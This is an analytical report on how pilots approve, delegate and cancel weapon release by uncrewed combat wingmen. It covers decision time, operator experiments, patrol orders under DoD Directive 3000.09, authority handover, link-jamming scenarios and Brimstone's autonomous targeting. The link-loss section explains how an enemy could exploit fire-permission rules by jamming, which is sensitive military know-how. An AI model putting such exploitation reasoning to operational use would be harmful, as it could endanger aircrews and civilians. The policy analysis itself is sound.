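The time available for decisions depends heavily on detection range. A stealthy or low-flying target that first appears at 80 km leaves no time for even one 15-second decision. But a team can gain time by sending a sensor forward. If wingman A flies 30 km ahead of wingman B with the same radar, it can detect the target 130 km from wingman B, which doubles the time for decisions. The technology that creates the demand for faster approval can therefore also allow slower approval, as long as the link between the aircraft works.

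The latest firing range is partly a choice as well. A commander might let an uncrewed aircraft wait longer than a crewed one, since nobody dies if the enemy fires first and hits it. If wingman B in the base case may wait until 40 km, the time before the latest shot grows from 67 to 100 seconds. This does not help if the target is about to launch a missile at a city or a crewed aircraft. There is far less time to defend against a missile already in flight.

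Large groups of targets are the hardest to approve in the time available. A pilot could approve four aircraft in close formation with a single command, which would save 45 seconds at the assumed pace. This would still be per-target approval only if the pilot had looked at the evidence for each aircraft.

### What experiments with operators found

Automation researchers call having a human in the loop "management by consent" and having a human on the loop "management by exception".

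Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets, using manual control, consent or exception. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others, but the researchers did not tell them which. Participants performed clearly better with consent than with either alternative. With only twelve participants, this is weak support for approving each target, and a later study by Ruff's group found no such difference.

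People can also consent to automated actions they should have stopped. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance included incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display design. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately.

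That last finding matters for wingmen because a pilot might approve the right target but miss that the software has attached the approval to a neighbouring track, or has chosen a launch position that puts a friendly aircraft at risk. It is uncertain, though, whether results from airliners apply to weapons. A fighter pilot may be more alert when approving a missile launch than an airline pilot is during a descent, but may also have less time and be under attack. The study also did not test the same pilots under management by exception, so it cannot show that a veto would have worked better.

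Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, put controllers, pilots and dispatchers through incidents in an imagined future system in which aircraft chose their own paths and controllers stepped in only for exceptions. The controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, but intervening late left them little time to solve the problem. A pilot with a veto over a wingman would face much the same dilemma. In the first seconds there may be no clear sign that the target is wrong, and by the time there is one, the wingman may already have fired.

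Asking the pilot for consent more often is not necessarily safer. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2013) tested how often software should propose new plans to a person supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the system perform worse. If an assistant revises its proposed shot every few seconds, the pilot may spend the available time reading revisions.

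A more recent experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), comes closer to the task of identification. It had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result supports the case for training better than it predicts how fighter pilots would behave.

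### When approval is a decision

An approval is a decision if the human would have refused a bad proposal. Suppose a pilot reviews every flag in the earlier classifier example, where 16% were wrong, and mistakenly refuses 5% of the hostile aircraft. If the pilot catches 10% of the wrong flags, 15% of the approved targets are still not hostile, barely less than 16%. That share falls to 9% if the pilot catches half of the wrong flags and to 2% if the pilot catches nine in ten.

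A pilot who never refuses a proposal may be inattentive or may have excellent software, so counting refusals is not enough to tell whether pilots are paying attention. Air forces could test this by inserting wrong proposals into simulators and exercises and counting how many the pilots catch at realistic speeds. The published accounts of the flight tests do not mention any proposal that a human refused.

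To catch a wrong proposal, the pilot needs time to examine it and evidence from a different source. The pilot also has to feel free to refuse. A squadron that treats every refusal as a missed opportunity would teach its pilots to fire early and trust the system, as the US Army had taught the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Defenders of per-target approval can reply, with some evidence, that better interfaces would prevent much of this. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose between two plans that a software agent proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better choices as the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and they didn't take longer or report a higher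 workload.

This is encouraging, but people have a strong reason to check an agent that is wrong three times in eight. Weapons software that an air force has accepted for service should be wrong far less often, and people tend to check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. The participants also trusted the agent more as its display improved, which is useful only if the agent is reliable.

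McMullen's team at Eglin has recommended ways to show pilots the planned actions and status of autonomous aircraft. A fighter's display could go further by showing the evidence against an attack next to the evidence for it, or by requiring the pilot to select the track before the approval button works. Selecting the track takes a second or two, and the base case above leaves ample time for that. However, changing the display can't provide data from a second sensor.

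## Approval given in advance

In the base case of the time budget, the pilot has time to approve only three targets before wingman B has to fire. Pre-delegated approval removes this limit. The human describes in advance which aircraft the wingman may attack, and the wingman fires at those that fit the description.

The table shows a hypothetical order of this kind for a combat air patrol, in which the Eurofighter and its two wingmen circle near the border and wait for intruders.

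| Condition | Patrol order |
|---|---|
| Target class | Enemy combat aircraft |
| Area | A zone 60 km long and 40 km wide on the defended side of the border |
| Time window | 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Number of shots | Two missiles, one per target |
| Minimum confidence | 95% that the aircraft is hostile |
| Excluded objects | Aircraft with a valid friendly reply, civil aircraft, and any target within 10 km of a civil aircraft |
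| Events that cancel the approval | An order to stop, a fault in the wingman's IFF receiver, or the target leaving the zone |

The cap on missiles limits the damage from a mistake to two aircraft, but doesn't make a mistake less likely. Setting the confidence threshold means choosing an acceptable error rate, which a pilot who approves one shot at a time never has to do. Whoever sets it at 95% accepts that up to one shot in 20 may be fired at an aircraft that isn't hostile, even if the software's percentages are accurate.

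Under the order, Wingman B needs the controller's permission to engage and the pilot's permission to release, both given in advance. If both people sign, they will have checked the order's conditions but not the particular aircraft that Wingman B later attacks. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second crosses the length of the zone in four minutes, so the traffic inside could change completely seven times before the order expires.

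Planners can write the conditions before take-off, when they have hours to work and a lawyer to consult. The pilot has more recent information but much less time. A sensible arrangement might be for the planners to set the outer limits and the pilot to activate or narrow the order in flight.

### The orders air forces already give

Air-defence crews have long worked under general permissions called weapons control orders. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets the crew fire at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly.

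The difference between weapons tight and weapons free is large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 aircraft are enemies, 900 are friends, and friends reply to 98% of IFF challenges. Under weapons free, a crew that relied on those replies alone could fire at all 100 enemies and at the 18 friends that did not reply.

When the pilot must approve each target, the wingman is in effect on weapons hold, and the pilot's command is the specific order to fire. The patrol order is closer to weapons tight, except that software identifies the targets.

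Commanders also use limits on place. They divide airspace into engagement zones, where either fighters or ground-based missiles have the main responsibility for shooting down intruders. For attacks on the ground they use kill boxes, blocks of space where aircraft may attack without coordinating each strike with the forces below. A crew in a kill box still has to identify each target and follow the rules of engagement. Under all these measures, the people given permission check the target themselves. Under the patrol order, which uses the same kinds of limits, the software makes that check.

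### Three aircraft that test the patrol order

Suppose an enemy pilot defects and flies a Sukhoi into the zone at 14:10. The aircraft is an enemy type, comes from an enemy airfield and gives no friendly reply, so wingman B fires. Defections by air are rare, but in 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 to Hakodate in Japan. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, which a defector might do by calling on the distress frequency or lowering the landing gear. A human who noticed such a signal would probably hold fire, but the wingman would do so only if the order listed these signals and the software could match the radio call to the right track.

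If the order includes the surrender signals, an enemy could imitate them to get through. The Protocol forbids killing by feigned surrender, but an air force would be unwise to rely on the enemy obeying it. When an aircraft gives the signals, an order to refer it to the pilot would be safer than an order to let it pass.

Now suppose a friendly jet returns from a strike with battle damage and a dead transponder. If 10% of the aircraft in the zone are hostile, the odds start at 1 to 9. Silence multiplies them by 50, as in the earlier IFF example. If all enemies but only one in five of the other aircraft enter from the enemy side, the direction of approach multiplies them by another 5:

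1/9 × 50 × 5 = 27.8

These odds correspond to a probability of about 97%, so the order lets the wingman shoot down the friendly aircraft. The condition about IFF faults doesn't prevent this, because the wingman's own receiver is working. The calculation is also wrong because it treats silence and direction as independent, when friendly aircraft returning from enemy territory are the most likely to have damaged transponders.

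The order could require positive evidence of an enemy aircraft type, such as the engine pattern in a radar echo, as well as 95% confidence. This would protect most friendly aircraft but let through some enemies at a poor angle to the radar. It would not protect friendly aircraft of the same type as the enemy's, and several NATO countries have flown Soviet-designed MiG-29s.

The last test is an enemy fighter that moves close to an airliner. Airliners may fly even near a war. Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only below 32,000 feet when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014. The order excludes any target within 10 km of a civil aircraft, but a missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes a minute to cover 60 km. In that minute, a fighter and an airliner approaching each other at a combined 500 metres per second close 30 km. To guarantee 10 km of separation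 when the missile arrives, the order would have to require 40 km at launch. One airliner in the middle of the zone would then block every shot, since the corners are only 36 km away.

Software could use the airliner's actual course to calculate a smaller margin, although the enemy pilot might turn towards the airliner after the launch. The distance rule also sets the same margin whatever is at stake. A commander might accept a small risk to an airliner to stop a bomber about to launch cruise missiles at a city, but no risk to stop a reconnaissance drone.

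With these changes, the wingman would attack in clear cases and refer unusual ones to the pilot. This is probably the best form of the order. But the unusual cases would still need a working link and 15 seconds of the pilot's time, and a pilot who had left the clear cases to the software might know little about the situation when asked to decide.

### Where American policy draws the line

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the most detailed public definitions of these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target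 groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft is not. The patrol order names a class, so under American definitions wingman B would be an autonomous weapon while it followed the order, even with tight limits on place, time and missiles.

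| What the human approves | Category for wingman B |
|---|---|
| One tracked aircraft | Semi-autonomous |
| A flight of four tracked aircraft, in whatever order the wingman chooses | Semi-autonomous |
| The same flight after it has scattered among other aircraft | Unclear |
| Any enemy combat aircraft in the zone, with a pilot able to stop each attack | Operator-supervised, and therefore autonomous |
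| The same, with nobody able to stop an attack | Autonomous |

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar unclear case on the ground. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would be responsible for an unlawful strike. For a wingman, much depends on whether it kept track of its targets. If wingman B has followed all four aircraft without a break, it can still attack the ones the pilot selected. If it lost them and then found a similar aircraft nearby, the software has arguably selected a new target.

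The category also depends on how the weapon's owner intends to use it. Just Security cites the Altius drone, whose maker, Anduril, also builds the YFQ-44A. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on an attack. The same drone could therefore be semi-autonomous under one operating procedure and autonomous under another, and an outside observer could not tell which by inspecting it.

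### What the US Air Force promised in July 2026

In its announcement of the YFQ-44A shot, the U.S. Air Force promises that wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons". It also quotes General White as saying that they can run the employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true only if "autonomously" refers to the decision to use a weapon in the first and to the execution of that decision in the second.

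The promise doesn't make clear how strictly the service uses the word. If the service follows the directive's definition, wingmen will attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, which rules out the patrol order. The announcement supports this reading by calling wingmen "semi-autonomous systems", although a press officer may not have been using the term as the directive defines it. On a looser reading, a wingman carrying out a patrol order isn't acting autonomously, because a human decided what it could attack.

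The service also requires a human operator to make the release decision, without specifying when. But it adds that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with a wingman that fires while its link is jammed.

White's phrase fits the patrol order if the employment sequence starts with the search for targets, but not if it starts after a human has approved a target. "Pilot-defined" doesn't specify whether the pilot also has engagement authority or needs a controller's permission to activate the parameters. The test supports only the narrower reading, in which a human approves the target first.

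Earlier in the year, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* had promised human authority over weapons release only "throughout development and testing". The July promise is stronger because it has no such end point, although a press release doesn't bind the service as a directive does.

The software may not be much of an obstacle to wider orders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), two companies are developing programs that let wingmen carry out complex actions from a pilot's basic directions. One of them, Shield AI, advertises that its system can complete missions "without human intervention". The article does not mention weapons release, but software that can turn a short instruction into a whole mission could probably also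 act on an order that specifies a target class and a zone.

### The senior review and the missing revision

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also have to verify that the weapon stops or requests more operator input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area.

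Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems don't need this review. If the Air Force fielded wingman B to attack only selected aircraft and later wanted to use the patrol order, it would need the review even if the change took a single software update. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need.

The review makes the patrol order harder to approve but doesn't forbid it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 reissue that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The reissue didn't ban them either. It added a flowchart and a working group that made the review easier to carry out, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent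 and to limit waivers. Without published reviews, outsiders can do little to check whether a wingman's conditions have widened.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon had not published an update by late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. The definitions above are the latest available, but the Pentagon may have changed them without publishing the changes.

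An unpublished targeting doctrine that the American military approved in April points towards wider delegation. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the story, quotes it as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare might require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine passage is about the future, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

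### Whether judgement can come before the attack

The case for pre-delegated approval is that it is a normal part of command. A commander who orders weapons tight doesn't approve each shot but remains responsible for the order. Planners with several hours and a lawyer may also judge better than a pilot with 15 seconds. The legal duty to take precautions also applies to those who plan an attack, so some of the judgement is already meant to be made in advance. Governments have acted on this argument, and in 2026 Britain set out a plan for weapons that would not need a human to approve each strike.

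American diplomats have made a similar argument at the United Nations. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Watts gave to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, reports that they cite decades of state practice with autonomous functions and say that autonomy can help carry out a commander's intent and reduce civilian harm. The Phalanx gun on British ships, for example, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. But an incoming missile close to a warship is much easier to describe in advance than a hostile aircraft in shared airspace.

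Opponents reply that a weapons-tight order goes to a person, who can notice things that whoever wrote it didn't foresee. A crew that sees a Sukhoi with its landing gear down can hold fire without a rule about landing gear, but an uncrewed wingman needs one. Proportionality is harder still, because a commander has to weigh it for a particular attack, and at 14:00 nobody knows which aircraft will enter the zone at 14:20, what it will be doing or who will be flying nearby.

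Part of this dispute depends on what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole half-hour patrol, the commander weighs harm and advantage at the right time, when giving the order. If each missile launch is a separate attack, the commander has weighed harm and advantage before the facts existed. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits a launch more naturally than a patrol, but it doesn't specify how long before the violence a person may make the judgement.

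A draft text at the UN talks in Geneva addressed part of this question by requiring a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. American and Russian negotiators removed the clause in September 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. That article relies on three unnamed Washington Post sources, and the draft wasn't binding.

Defenders of advance approval can answer the proportionality objection by limiting such approval to places like open sea that airliners have left. An attack on an enemy fighter there is unlikely to harm civilians, so there is little to weigh. They can also limit how long the order lasts. If something that would change the commander's mind happens in the zone once every five hours on average, the chance of it happening is about 10% in a 30-minute window but less than 1% in a two-minute one. On this view, per-target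 approval is advance approval with the shortest window, since even a pilot who approves a single shot decides some seconds before the missile leaves.

That is a good argument for short orders over empty sea. It is much weaker for a 30-minute order near an airway, where the conditions either block most shots or leave the software to handle cases that nobody thought about. Giving a pilot a veto may not solve this problem. Watts found that as air-defence operators changed from active controllers to passive supervisors, some seem to have lost track of the situation and of how the system made its targeting decisions. The opponents' case also has a weakness, because they assume that a person at the moment of attack would use the judgement that the law requires. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and still fired at the Tornado. A well-written condition might do better than a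 frightened crew in a case that planners can foresee, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

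## How an approval reaches the weapon and how it is withdrawn

Suppose the Eurofighter pilot approves a shot at the approaching aircraft. The missile is under wingman B, 20 km away, so the approval has to pass through several computers and a radio link before the wingman can launch it. A cancellation has to cover the same distance before the launch.

### From the cockpit to the missile

The pilot selects the track on the display and confirms the shot. The U.S. Department of Defense's non-binding *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that firing require at least two messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. The controller should send each message with a separate action, and the aircraft should act on them only if they arrive in the right order, so that a single slip of the finger or corrupted message can't launch a missile.

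The guide adds that "both messages should not originate within" the launching aircraft. This may mean that neither message can come from the wingman, or only that at least one must come from outside. On the second reading, the wingman's software could arm the missile and wait for the pilot's order to fire.

The wingman must also check that the order is genuine. The fighter's computer can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key. Wingman B repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key, and if the codes match, the sender had the key and nobody has altered the message. An enemy who can't forge an approval could still record a real one and transmit it again, so each message also needs a number that the wingman accepts only once.

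For German wingmen, an approval may pass through a targeting pod on its way to the weapon. FlightGlobal reports that Airbus and the Israeli company Rafael are adding a communications function to the Litening 5 pod, so that a Eurofighter can command Valkyries with only minor changes to its avionics. If approvals go through the pod, a fault in it would block cancellations as well as approvals.

Wingman B's mission computer checks that it holds the approved track and that the target is in range. It then passes the order to the stores management system, the computer that keeps count of the weapons on board and controls their power, arming and release. This system gives the missile its target data and launches it if the interlocks allow, each of which blocks the launch until a condition is met, such as the weapons-bay doors being open. The guide recommends at least two independent safety features,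 each able to prevent a launch alone. It also recommends keeping power away from the firing circuits until the last moment, so that a short circuit can't set off the missile.

The U.S. Air Force tested this chain in stages before the YFQ-44A's live shot. The aircraft first carried inert weapons. Testers then checked its data link with the weapon system in a simulated environment to make sure it executed operator commands precisely.

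These precautions guard against accidental launches and forged orders, but not against a mistaken approval. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado intended to fire, so even perfect interlocks would not have prevented the launch.

### Keeping the software apart

A wingman needs flight-critical software to stay in the air, mission autonomy to choose its route and propose actions, and weapons control to run the stores management system. Engineers try to keep these programs separate so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others.

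| Software | What it could do wrongly without separation |
|---|---|
| Flight-critical software | Restart a shared computer after a fault and erase a cancellation that has just arrived |
| Mission autonomy | Generate its own fire command, or use so much computing time that the aircraft becomes unstable |
| Weapons control | Turn the aircraft towards a target and into the path of a friendly jet |

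The U.S. Department of Defense's guide says that AI should not control the engage and fire functions or be able to bypass the safeguards on arming. As an example of this kind of separation, it describes a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. Separation also makes testing more practical, because engineers can test a small, fixed program far more thoroughly than a learning system. The guide also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a fixed program reviews what the autonomous system plans to do and can stop it.

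Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, one of the new wingmen, describes a similar division in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). He writes that software might one day control the aircraft from engine start until its return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. He also warns that a bug in the latest update can cause mistakes, however well the agent was trained. If weapons control is separate from the flight software, such a bug might send the aircraft the wrong way but couldn't produce a valid order to fire.

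The US Air Force's reference architecture for wingmen also separates mission autonomy from the aircraft's hardware, but the aim, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System Across YFQ-44A and YFQ-42 Combat*, is to let the service replace one supplier's software with another's. A buyer can't treat this separation as proof of a safety barrier, because software that is easy to replace may still have too much access to the weapons.

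Even a strict barrier can't correct a wrong track, because weapons control relies on other software to supply it.

### Handing over control

An uncrewed aircraft may change controllers several times in one flight. In the MQ-28 test, for example, an operator on the radar aircraft took custody after take-off. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, sets out how control stations and uncrewed aircraft exchange commands. A draft of its third edition defines five levels of interoperability.

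| Level | What the control station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly, through another station |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

The levels are independent, and the draft counts weapons as payload. One controller could therefore fly wingman B at level 4 while another controls its missiles at level 3. The draft also allows separate control of each payload station, so two people could in principle control different missiles on the same aircraft. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists a later version from April 2017, which may differ in detail.

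The standard leaves operating concepts to the nations that use it, so level 3 access to a missile gives nobody engagement authority.

The U.S. Department of Defense's guide recommends that during a handover, the outgoing controller stay in charge until the incoming one confirms that all the necessary data has arrived. The outgoing controller then sends a message telling the other to take over. If that message gets lost, the outgoing controller thinks the handover is complete while the incoming one is still waiting. Adding more confirmations doesn't remove the problem, because the last one can always get lost too.

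A better solution is for the wingman to keep the only valid record of who holds release authority. It would accept fire commands only from that person, and would change the record only on an order from the current holder, or from a named superior if the holder has been shot down. Each handover would get a new number, and the wingman would reject commands that carry an old one. The two controllers might still be unsure for a few seconds which of them was in charge, and at worst nobody could fire for a moment, but the aircraft could not accept fire commands from both.

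The guide's handover procedure also needs a rule for approvals already stored on the aircraft, which it doesn't cover. Suppose the pilot approves a target for wingman B and then hands the wingman to the controller on the radar aircraft. If the approval remains valid, the wingman may fire 20 seconds later on the pilot's approval, when the controller doesn't expect it. Cancelling all approvals at handover would prevent this, but the controller would have to approve the target again.

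The guide says that an aircraft should obey one authorised "control entity" at a time, but this entity can be software. The software may consent to a weapon's release under criteria an operator set or verified. A government that wants exactly one human to hold release authority would therefore have to specify that the entity must be a person.

More than one person can hold the power to stop an attack. The guide suggests considering a cease-fire control for several operators during range tests and training. There is a good argument for doing the same in combat, because other people in the USS Gettysburg's strike group had information that could have prevented it from firing at friendly jets. But an enemy who steals any one of the extra keys could disarm the wingman.

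### Withdrawing an approval before release

Suppose wingman B needs 30 seconds after the approval to reach its launch position, and a message takes two seconds to arrive. If the pilot sees the target lower its landing gear 29 seconds after the approval and cancels at once, the missile leaves one second before the cancellation arrives. The pilot's display may still show the missile on the aircraft when the pilot cancels. The display would be more useful if it counted down to 28 seconds after the approval, the last moment at which a cancellation can work.

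The U.S. Department of Defense's guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own communications path, and sending the operator an acknowledgement. Until the acknowledgement arrives, the pilot has to assume that the attack may continue. The guide also gives the example of an abort switch that requires two actions in sequence, to prevent accidental presses. This makes sense for a switch that ends a mission or destroys an aircraft, but a single action seems better for cancelling a shot, because an accidental press usually means only a missed opportunity to fire.

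Pilots also have to recognise when something is wrong. Search supervised the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of the new wingmen. The software was trying to hold a height and speed within a defined area when it made an inappropriate turn, and he ordered the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. He still argues that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits, because an agent may find a good solution that a human didn't anticipate.

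That advice is reasonable for routes but risky for weapons. A pilot who waits to see whether an odd manoeuvre is clever may wait until it is too late to cancel. It is safer to withhold the shot first and judge the manoeuvre afterwards.

Search also points out that a pilot intercepting an enemy at maximum speed might have time for only one command every five minutes. At the earlier closing speed of 600 metres per second, the wingman and its target would close 180 km in that time, more than the distance between them when the attack began. An approval therefore needs to expire on its own if the pilot is too busy to cancel it.

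The guide recommends that target approvals expire after a time that suits the mission. A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 km during a 30-second approval, which may be acceptable over open sea but not beside an airway.

An approval's time limit should run from the pilot's decision, not from the message's arrival. The NATO draft warns that its interface may guarantee delivery of a message but not how long delivery takes. If an enemy jams the link and the network keeps resending the approval, it could arrive a minute late, when the jamming stops. Wingman B can discard it only if the approval carries an expiry time and the two aircraft's clocks agree.

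### Stopping or redirecting a missile in flight

Some missiles can receive new instructions after launch. The European Meteor, which the Eurofighter carries, has a two-way data link that lets it report back and receive updates, including a new target. Such a link doesn't necessarily include a command to destroy the missile, though. Without one, the crew might have to steer the missile towards empty sky, or stop supporting it and hope that it misses.

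The crew has little time to withdraw an approval after launch. The missile in the airliner example takes a minute to cover 60 km. If it stops accepting commands when its seeker takes over for the last 15 km, the crew has 45 seconds, minus the link delay, to notice the mistake and respond. An aborted missile also has to come down somewhere, which can endanger people if it is over a city.

Retargeting a missile to a second aircraft avoids wasting it but starts a new attack. The second aircraft needs separate identification, permission from whoever holds engagement authority, and approval from the pilot. Otherwise the pilot's approval of the first attack could be treated as consent to a second killing.

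### When the link fails

An approval and a cancellation both need a working link. An enemy can prevent the shot by jamming the link before the approval, or prevent a cancellation by jamming it just afterwards. The 2012 edition of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addresses part of this problem. If communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not autonomously select and engage targets or target groups that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

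That wording comes from the 2012 edition, so it shouldn't be quoted as the text of the 2023 edition that replaced it. Human Rights Watch notes that the newer edition drops "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon but defines an operator as a person. Software therefore can't count as the operator, despite the deletion.

The 2012 clause forbids attacks on new targets but lets a wingman finish an attack that a human has already approved. It sets no time limit, so the expiry time in the 2021 guide is an important addition. The clause applies only to semi-autonomous weapons. Under the patrol order, the senior review would deal with how wingman B behaves without a link.

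Designers have four main options for an armed wingman that loses its link.

| Design | What wingman B does | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Cancels its approvals and flies a preset route | The missiles leave the fight, perhaps on a predictable route |
| Hold fire | Continues to fly with the team but doesn't shoot | Protection from its missiles while the jamming lasts |
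| Complete the approved attack | Fires at the target the pilot selected | The pilot can't cancel if the situation changes |
| Continue under advance approval | Fires at any aircraft that fits the order | Nobody can correct it if decoys draw its fire |

Holding fire is safe for friendly aircraft but can be easy for an enemy to exploit. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that a system should lose permissions immediately when the evidence behind them degrades, and regain them only deliberately. Suppose wingman B loses permission to fire after five seconds of silence and needs a minute of uninterrupted contact to regain it. An enemy who jams the link for five seconds in every minute could stop it from firing for the whole battle. Requiring a shorter period of contact would reduce this weakness but increase the risk of restoring permission too early.

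Advance approval removes that reward because the wingman can still shoot, which is the best military argument for it. But it also lets the enemy choose when human supervision ends, and an enemy with decoys could wait until they were in place.

A team may fall silent because its signals are jammed or because it has stopped transmitting to avoid detection. The U.S. Department of Defense's guide says that an aircraft should distinguish planned silence from an unexpected loss of contact. It also describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before its link fails. If contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state". This could mean either attacking or holding fire, so the order would need to specify which.

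According to Search, traditional aircraft that lose contact follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so people know in advance what the aircraft will do. Under the NATO draft, planners similarly choose the emergency actions before a mission and decide how much priority to give them over finishing it. There is a strong case for keeping fixed rules for lost contact, even if the wingman's software chooses its own actions in other situations, because friendly air-defence crews need to predict what an armed aircraft that is out of contact will do as it flies towards them.

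If the link drops under per-target approval, the most defensible rule is probably to let the wingman complete an approved attack until the approval expires, then make it hold fire, and send it home if the link stays down. With a 30-second expiry, jamming could stop the pilot from cancelling a launch for at most 30 seconds. The rule would satisfy the 2012 clause, although an enemy could still stop the wingman from firing by jamming the link for longer. Airbus says the Valkyrie will operate "fully autonomous or commanded by a Eurofighter", according to FlightGlobal. Germany would need to know whether losing the link switches the aircraft from commanded to autonomous operation, and whether it may still fire afterwards.

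## Missiles that select a target after launch

When a pilot approves a shot at one tracked aircraft, the missile's seeker still has to find that aircraft at the end of the flight. Some missiles instead fly to an area and attack a target there that no human has chosen. If air forces accept this from a missile, they could arguably accept it from an uncrewed wingman too. The best-documented European precedent is Brimstone, an air-to-ground missile that the European company MBDA builds for the Royal Air Force.

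### How Brimstone finds a vehicle

Britain wanted Brimstone for use against massed enemy armour. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons*, a Cold War battlefield had a fairly clear front line, so a crew could fire towards the enemy and rely on the missile to find tanks. A jet passing over a column would have had little time to aim at one tank after another. The RAF's requirements therefore included a low crew workload and several kills in one pass, according to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* by Mulholland (2006), weapons leader of a squadron that flew the Tornado, the first jet to carry the missile.

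Before launch, the missile needs a target position, the distances at which to start and stop searching, a self-destruct point and an attack mode. It flies towards the area by inertial navigation, calculating its position from its own movements. At the start distance, its radar starts sweeping the ground ahead. The radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about three millimetres, short enough to show the shape of a vehicle.

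Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the missile's computer compares the radar returns with signatures in its memory and selects the highest-priority target in view. The missile then tracks that vehicle and dives onto it. If it finds no match before reaching the stop distance, it destroys itself.

In this mode the crew sets the area and the type of vehicle to attack, and the missile selects the individual vehicle. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm research institute, compares this with loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The operator must assess before launch whether friendly forces or civilians are in the area, because in the radar mode nobody can intervene afterwards.

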